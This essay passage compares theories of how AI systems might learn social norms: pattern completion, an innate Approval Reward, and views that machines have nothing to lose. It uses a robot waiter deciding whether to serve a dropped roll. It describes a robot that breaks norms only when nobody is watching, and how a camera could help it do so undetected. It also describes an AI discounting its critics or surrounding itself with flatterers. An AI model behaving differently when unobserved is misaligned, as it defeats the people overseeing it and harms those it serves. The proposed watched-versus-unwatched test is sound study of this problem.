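With enough repetition, a rule people once had to remember becomes a habit. In a language model, the equivalent is a rule moving from the prompt into the weights. Leibo and colleagues think habits usually win when they conflict with explicit rules. This could explain the condolence letter, because the assistant can state the rule when asked, but a request for a chatty style triggers a stronger pattern. More training on tactful letters might fix that, even if the model can't feel shame. The theory could also explain why a new prompt made early chatbots offensive,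 since the prompt may have changed their answer to "What kind of person am I?"

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion explains those effects more simply than rewards do. That claim is hard to test, because a defender can redescribe almost any response to a reward as a learned pattern. The theory also starts with adults who already know their culture, and explains less about how children learn it. An innate drive like Approval Reward could help explain that, since children who enjoy approval have a reason to notice what earns it. If so, people may need the drive to learn norms in the first place, even though a language model can learn many of the same patterns from human writing.

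### Whose disapproval matters

People care more about disapproval from some people than from others. Byrnes gives the example of 13-year-olds, who copy 17-year-olds but ignore the norms of 40-year-olds or deliberately break them. He thinks criticism also loses its effect when people pay no attention to the critic, see the critic as an enemy, or mistake the criticism for approval.

People can also avoid disapproval by dropping friends who dislike their interests or, if they are powerful, by surrounding themselves with flatterers. A powerful AI with a similar drive might do the same. Byrnes suggests that developers could make an AI treat everyone as a friend, but he isn't sure this would work. In his theory, people partly simulate what others feel, so an AI with no capacity for spite might misunderstand people who have it. The change also wouldn't stop the AI from treating its critics as unimportant.

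Pattern completion seems to avoid this problem, because people can learn a norm from a sanction, or from gossip about one, without wanting to please the person who disapproves. But they still have to judge whether that person's disapproval reflects what others think. A model that gave every complaint equal weight would learn the preferences of whoever complained most.

### When nobody is watching

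If the robot drops a roll in an empty dining room, nobody can frown at it. A robot that cares only about actual reactions has no reason to fetch a fresh one, so the expected cost of serving the roll is really

λ × P(someone sees) × P(disapproval if they see).

Supporters of socialising AI want the machine to act as if it always had an audience. Doing so removes the middle term, so the penalty is 4.5 points whether or not anyone is in the room. They note that people follow norms to avoid punishment, to gain esteem or to meet others' expectations, and that only the last of these motives works without an audience. This approach would still depend on the machine having an accurate model of people. If it wrongly predicted that guests didn't mind food from the floor, it would serve the roll.

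Byrnes thinks people are at least slightly reluctant to break norms even when they are sure nobody will find out. He compares this to the fear of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which doesn't immediately go away when you know the spider can't escape. He still expects some people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it. Browning and LeCun would also need something like conscience to explain the reluctance, because a secret violation doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

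The questions in the theory of pattern completion don't mention an audience. If the robot's answer to "What kind of person am I?" is "a conscientious waiter", it should fetch a fresh roll even in an empty room. But people also write about what others do in secret. Suppose one waiter in five serves the original roll when alone. A model that accurately imitated waiters in general would do the same one time in five. More accurate prediction wouldn't help, because the model already predicts correctly what waiters do.

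### When the norm is a bad one

Sensitivity to disapproval helps people learn bad norms as well as good ones. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can be arbitrary or harmful, and say that a model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different implicit norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. Byrnes expects people to end up caring about almost anything their friends care about. Browning and LeCun say that social pressure pushes offensive behaviour to the margins of society. But trolls can use the same pressure against polite people.

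Supporters of socialising AI illustrate this problem with examples such as a television experiment in which the mentalist Derren Brown had people pressured into committing what they believed was murder. The participants might have resisted if they had known that a huge audience was watching. The supporters therefore want the expected disapproval of wider society to outweigh pressure from the people in the room.

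Following the norms of wider society helps only when they are better than those of the people present. In a town that approved of racial segregation, a robot waiter that followed them would turn away a black customer even if everyone at the table wanted him to stay. Supporters of this approach would add fixed limits, such as a ban on killing, and hope that more advanced systems will learn to criticise the norms around them. Setting those limits brings back some of the difficulty of specifying values, but a short list of prohibitions is much easier to write than a complete account of what people care about.

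Widely used models could also affect which norms survive. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of the group. If millions of people rely on the same few assistants, and those assistants keep to existing norms, reformers may find it harder to reach such a threshold. Developers could also speed up a change by retraining the assistants, whether or not the new norm was better.

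### What cameras and microphones would change

If norm-following is pattern completion, sight and sound could help a great deal. With a camera, a model can better identify its situation, such as a funeral rather than a party. Training on footage could also put implicit norms into the model's weights, and the model wouldn't need a separate motive to follow them.

Supporters of socialising AI consider nonverbal signals essential. Cameras and microphones would let a machine detect disapproval from those signals, but developers would still have to make its goals depend on what it detected.

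Browning and LeCun say that social scripts don't depend mainly on words, since tourists can order a meal by pointing. A camera could therefore help a chatbot to conform, but in their view the main problem would remain, because the chatbot would still have nothing to lose.

The same is true of the AI that Byrnes worries about, which has an ordinary reward instead of Approval Reward. A camera could even make its behaviour worse by showing it when nobody is looking. Suppose that guests see 70% of dropped rolls and that a robot without a camera can't tell which. Serving a dropped roll gains it 3 points but loses it an average of 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15, so it always fetches a fresh one. A camera would improve its predictions, which would let it break the norm undetected by serving the 30% of rolls that nobody saw fall.

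Researchers could test for this by first asking the robot whether waiters should serve food that has fallen on the floor. If it says no, they could have it drop rolls while guests are facing it and while they are facing away, and count how many it serves in each case. A robot that serves more of them when guests are facing away knows the norm but treats disapproval only as something to avoid.
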